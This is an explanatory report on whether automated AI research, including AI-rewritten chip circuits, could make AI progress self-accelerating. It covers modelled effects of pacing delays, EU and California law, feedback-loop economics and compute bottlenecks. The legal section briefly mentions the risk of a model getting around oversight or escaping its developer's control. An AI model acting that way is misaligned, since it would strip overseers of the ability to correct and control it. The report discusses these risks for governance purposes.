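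The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated what these measures achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the median results from the group's model:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
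| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods have more effect because they apply again with every new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September that pacing could gain "an extra year or two".

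These figures are uncertain, and the two analyses don't confirm each other because both use the same model. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The estimate also measures only the delay in capabilities, whereas Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to secure the model and improve its alignment. If Anthropic succeeds at both, the six weeks could be worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

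Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour. The disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs. Waiting periods are useful if it needs only a few more months, but far too short if it needs many years.

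### What the law requires

EU and California law both require companies to assess certain risks from their most capable models, but neither limits how fast automated AI research may proceed. Both laws only partly cover research inside a company.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development, but Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Act covers a model that OpenAI already sells, but it is much less clear what applies to one that OpenAI uses only for its own research.

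The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the act, goes further. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and its signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This promise comes closest to the framework's halt at Critical, but each company defines its own risk levels, and none of the levels OpenAI has published under the code depends on the speed of research.

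In the United States, the states have led on AI regulation so far, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly summarize its assessments of those risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

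OpenAI complies with the California act through its Frontier Governance Framework, which the act obliges it to follow. Its promise to halt at Critical is in a different document, the Preparedness Framework. Very fast research also isn't a catastrophic risk under the act unless it leads to a single incident of mass harm, for instance because a model escapes its developer's control.

Amodei's proposed law would change this by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as releases. He wants the law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also supports placing outside evaluators inside the companies, but it is voluntary.

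## Could AI that improves its own hardware make progress run away?

Limits on the speed of AI research matter most if progress can keep accelerating by itself. Whether it can depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next and how long each round takes. Hardware rounds take far longer than software rounds, but hardware research has historically brought bigger gains for the same effort.

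### Software, chip technology and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) splits the hardware loop in two, which gives three feedback loops when the software loop is included. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways people use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories and mine the raw materials.

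The three researchers, who work at the research organisation Forethought, estimated how long each loop takes and how far it could go. They call their estimates very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Possible gain before physical limits | Odds that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 10¹² times | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 10⁶ times | 65% |
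| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth | 80% |

The odds assume that AI has taken over all the work in the loop and that no regulation or conflict gets in the way.

To estimate the software ceiling, Davidson and colleagues assumed that the first AI as good as the best people would take 10²⁹ calculations to train. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so AI training could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They guess that a further ten-million-fold gain might be possible. The chip ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing must use to erase one bit. Today's way of making chips would allow only about a hundredfold improvement.

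The circuits that OpenAI's models rewrote for AMD and Jalapeño belong to the chip technology loop, and the kernels they wrote for Jalapeño belong to the software loop. Neither company reported that the models worked on chip production.

Circuit design is the fastest part of the chip technology loop, because a factory can often print a new design on the machines it has. A better printing machine from ASML must first be built and installed. Davidson and colleagues write that printing can begin within weeks, but that producing as many new chips as are already in use takes much longer. The time from Jalapeño's tape-out to its planned first deployment was 13 months.

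Rewriting RTL can supply only a small part of the loop's possible gains. Making chips a hundred times better would take 35 successive improvements of 14%, each across a whole chip. Arithmetic circuits alone can't provide that, because if they fill 30% of a chip, shrinking them to nothing would free only 30% of its area. Much of the past progress in chips came from smaller transistors, which depend on manufacturing research at companies like TSMC and ASML.

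### When does progress accelerate?

A loop in which each improvement helps produce the next may not speed up. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), whether it does depends on *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into a problem doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. After total effort has doubled, AI is 2^*r* times as efficient, so it gets 2^*r* times as much research done per month. But doubling the total again takes twice as much effort as before. Therefore

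time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2 / 2^*r*

Each doubling takes the same time as the last if *r* is exactly 1, less time if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. The table shows five turns of the loop. Each turn is one doubling of total effort, and the first takes 12 months.

| Turn | Months, *r* = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards | Months, *r* = 1.3 | Efficiency afterwards |
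|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 1.6 times | 12.0 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.6 times | 9.7 | 6.1 times |
| 3 | 18.2 | 4.3 times | 7.9 | 15 times |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.0 times | 6.4 | 37 times |
| 5 | 27.6 | 11 times | 5.2 | 91 times |

When *r* is 0.7, AI still improves, but five turns take almost eight years and the sixth would take nearly three more. At 1.3, five turns take less than three and a half years. If *r* stayed at 1.3 forever, infinitely many turns would fit into 64 months, which is what "runaway" means in these models. In reality, *r* falls as the easy improvements run out or progress nears a physical limit. For example, the human population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 to 400 million and 40 years to grow from 3.2 to 6.4 billion, but that acceleration has since ended.

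Now suppose that every gain has to come through new chips, that these take two years to make and install (close to Jalapeño's 22 months), and that research pauses until they are installed. At *r* = 1.3, the five turns take 36, 34, 32, 30 and 29 months, or more than 13 years. At *r* = 0.7, the same five turns take almost 18 years. Even at 1.3, no turn can take less than two years, so the growth rate levels off at a factor of about 2.5 every two years. The world's stock of AI computing power already grows faster than that, mainly because companies buy more chips.

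But companies keep designing chips while they wait. OpenAI was already working on the second and third generations of Jalapeño before it deployed the first. If AI keeps working using the chips it already has, total effort may double several times during each two-year wait. In the long run, each wait would then include roughly 1.3 times as many doublings as the one before, for example 2, then 2.6, then 3.4. Progress would still accelerate, but over many years, so researchers would have time to notice it. AI might also shorten the wait, though some manufacturing steps are hard to speed up.

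An *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast acceleration in software either. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a more detailed formula:

time for the next doubling of software = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

*p* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work and for the limited computing power available for experiments. With their median values of *r* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. After ten doublings, software would be a thousand times better, but progress would be just 1.4 times as fast. On these values, most of the speedup comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, which they estimate at a factor of eight.

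### What is *r* for software and for chips?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed result has been falling by a factor of about 2.51 a year, while research staff at the leading AI companies has grown 2.36-fold. This gives

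*r* = ln(2.51) / ln(2.36) = 1.07

with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The central value is just above the threshold, but the range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that runs away.

Other estimates have the same problem. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI that found 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and about 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 and doubled it because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer be growing and ideas would get harder to find. Each adjustment is sensible, but they are large enough that a somewhat different judgement at one step could move the estimate below 1.

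For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from evidence that each doubling of all research inputs produced about five doublings of computation per dollar. They reduce this figure to 3 because they assume that 60% of those inputs were human thinking, which AI could replace. They then double it to 6 because more computing power also allows more capable models, and lower it to about 4 because the easiest gains are gone. They expect it to fall further as the technology approaches its limits, but not below 1.

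If these numbers are right, the hardware loop is much stronger than the software loop but also much slower. But the evidence for the figure of 4 comes from the whole chip industry, including its transistor research, so it can't be applied to AI that rewrites arithmetic circuits, where gains may run out much sooner. AMD could show whether they do by publishing the gain in each generation and the engineering and AI effort behind it. If the same effort brought gains of 14%, then 7%, then 3%, circuit design would be a one-off improvement.

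In these models, the *r* values of the loops add up, so a software loop at 0.7 and a hardware loop at 0.5 could accelerate together even though neither could alone. The hardware contribution would still arrive late.

Tadepalli argues that *r* for efficiency is only half of the condition. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of its AI, but no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. AI must therefore also learn to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks that only people can do will limit progress. Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizons to estimate this second return at 3.45, well above the required 1.

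Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the model would. AI companies could measure that rate by recording how much computing power each new model needs to match an older model's results.

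### Is the loop sustaining itself now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether the loop is already strong enough. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiplied three quantities:

- Return to research: doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency about once, so this is roughly 1.
- Effect of efficiency on capability: each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
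- Effect of capability on research: each additional point has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

At 9% a point, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each doubling would have to make research twice as productive, which takes about 15% a point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. They add that the 9% figure has been rising and could pass 15% soon.

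The 9% is the weakest of the three numbers because it relies on reported productivity gains, which are hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others. A different test may already be under way at OpenAI, which wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the agents have sharply increased research effort, efficiency should soon improve faster than its old trend. If that improvement doesn't appear, either the agents add little or *r* is low.

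The acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of AI development that are easy to check, but is then held back by the other parts. Kernels and circuits are easy to check and have limited room for improvement, so fast progress on them would not be good evidence of a lasting acceleration.

### Does scarce computing power hold back the software loop?

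Even a million AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how well thinking can replace experiments. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

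Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that decade. If companies can easily substitute computing power for employees, they should have bought far more of it per employee. They did, using about 2.6% more per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power. This evidence suggests that computing power and employees are good substitutes, and that a software explosion is at least possible.

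Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grew, experiments close to their size became more expensive relative to salaries, but companies kept paying for them. The estimate of substitutability fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers would add nothing without more large experiments. Software progress could then run away only if new ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause an explosion.

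The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The definitions differ, but the gap is large enough to make the assumption doubtful. Cunningham's group calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

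Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which appeared a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, gives the most detailed case that computing power won't stop the loop early. It uses this formula:

pace of progress = [½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labour^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

All three quantities equal 1 today. When *ρ* is negative, labour can't fully replace compute, so the pace can't exceed compute × 2^(−1/*ρ*) however much labour AI adds. Studies of other industries put *ρ* between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap AI progress with today's compute at 2 to 100 times today's pace.

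Forethought gives several reasons to expect weaker limits in AI research. The studies compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply labour by thousands. They also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in how smart they are. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Over the past ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen significantly, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This last point is the best answer to Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate, because it uses their own measure.

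Sceptics can reply that some discoveries appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others that found pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. An AI confined to small experiments might miss much of that progress. Allowing for a serious bottleneck, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

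Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the disagreement depends on whether the most important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Companies could test this by listing their best ideas of recent years and checking whether small experiments would have revealed them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which a company randomly varies how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

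### Why a bottleneck would make better chips more valuable

If computing power is scarce, progress depends increasingly on chips as AI supplies more labour. The table applies Forethought's formula to a case where AI has already multiplied research labour by 1,000. Chips then improve by 14%, the most generous reading of the AMD result.

| *ρ* | Highest possible pace | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Added by 14% better chips |
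|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 6 times today's | 5 times | 13% |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 10 times | 11% |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 18 times | 9% |
| 0 | No limit | 32 times | 7% |

In the top row, AI labour already contributes nearly all it can, and research speeds up by almost the full 14%. A company in this position would therefore have good reason to put its AI to work on chips. The hardware loop, with its delay of about two years, would then determine the rate of progress.

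The kind of chip matters too, since Jalapeño would help with training experiments mostly by freeing GPUs. If large experiments limit research, as in Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, a company would also have to avoid training a bigger model every time it got a better chip. If its largest training runs grew as fast as its research computing power, it could run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

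Davidson and colleagues consider a "bumpy" scenario of this kind fairly plausible. Software improves rapidly, but after about a thousandfold gain, progress slows until better chips and more factories are available. A hardware-led acceleration would depend on TSMC, ASML and suppliers in several countries, so no AI company could carry it out alone. That would give governments more time and more places to intervene than a software explosion inside one company.

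### Compounding as a business advantage

OpenAI presents its flywheel of better infrastructure, better models and more revenue as good news. Friar describes a similar cycle as a "compounding advantage" that also pays for safety. She cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently.

The best argument for her view is that each part of this cycle already exists. Cunningham and colleagues model it as an economic loop and write that such effects already occur inside AI companies. They also show that the loop could in principle accelerate progress even if algorithms stopped contributing to their own improvement, since revenue from more capable AI would pay for more computing power and data.

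But growth can compound without its rate rising, as savings do at a fixed 5% interest. Friar's cycle could therefore make OpenAI richer every year without making AI progress run away. If the cycle did produce an acceleration, it would bring the risk that the Preparedness Framework describes, which Friar doesn't discuss. OpenAI could show which is happening by publishing its research spending, adjusted for the prices of chips and labour, next to a fixed measure of progress. Progress would stay roughly in line with spending if the cycle only compounded, but in a self-sustaining acceleration it would keep speeding up even if spending stayed level.

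### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

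Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company needs ever more research effort to stay on its old trend. AI could supply much of that effort and so be a major factor in the gains while the trend stays the same, as happens in a loop with *r* below 1. Alternatively, the effect may have grown between the period the October report covered and the November interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

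Google DeepMind could resolve this by continuing to publish the index, along with figures for its computing power and research staff. If the index began to rise faster while those inputs grew at their usual rate, Kavukcuoglu's account would imply an acceleration. A trial comparing similar teams, some using this year's models and others last year's, would show how much of the current trend depends on AI.

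### Fast research and slow institutions

Forecasters who expect a rapid take-off think software improvements alone may be enough to cause it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI able to fully automate AI development could lead to dramatically more advanced systems within months, on the same chips. It acknowledges that limited experiments and long training runs would slow the process, but describes plausible ways around both. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They consider the *AI 2027* scenario more aggressive, estimating that it involves about six years of progress in eight months.

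On this view, AI-designed chips would hardly matter at first, because the explosion would be over before they arrived. The clearest test would be a period in which a company automated its research while its computing power stayed flat. New chips would not be essential if each step in capability still came sooner than the last, but if progress slowed until new chips arrived, the sceptics would be right about the bottleneck.

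In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative but expect its effect on society to be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Their claim is mainly about AI's effects, so a rapid acceleration inside a laboratory wouldn't refute it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

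The forecasters' best reply is that an AI company can reorganise its own research much faster than hospitals, banks or governments can change. Dangerous capabilities could therefore appear before the rest of society adapted, and slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection. Kapoor and colleagues partly share this concern, since they want society's resilience to be central to managing AI risks. The rest of the disagreement depends on how long a large jump in capability takes to show up in the output of firms outside the AI industry. If that lag stayed at several years while models improved much faster, organisations would be the bottleneck. If it shrank with each new generation of models, the technology would be overcoming the obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues expect to hold it back.
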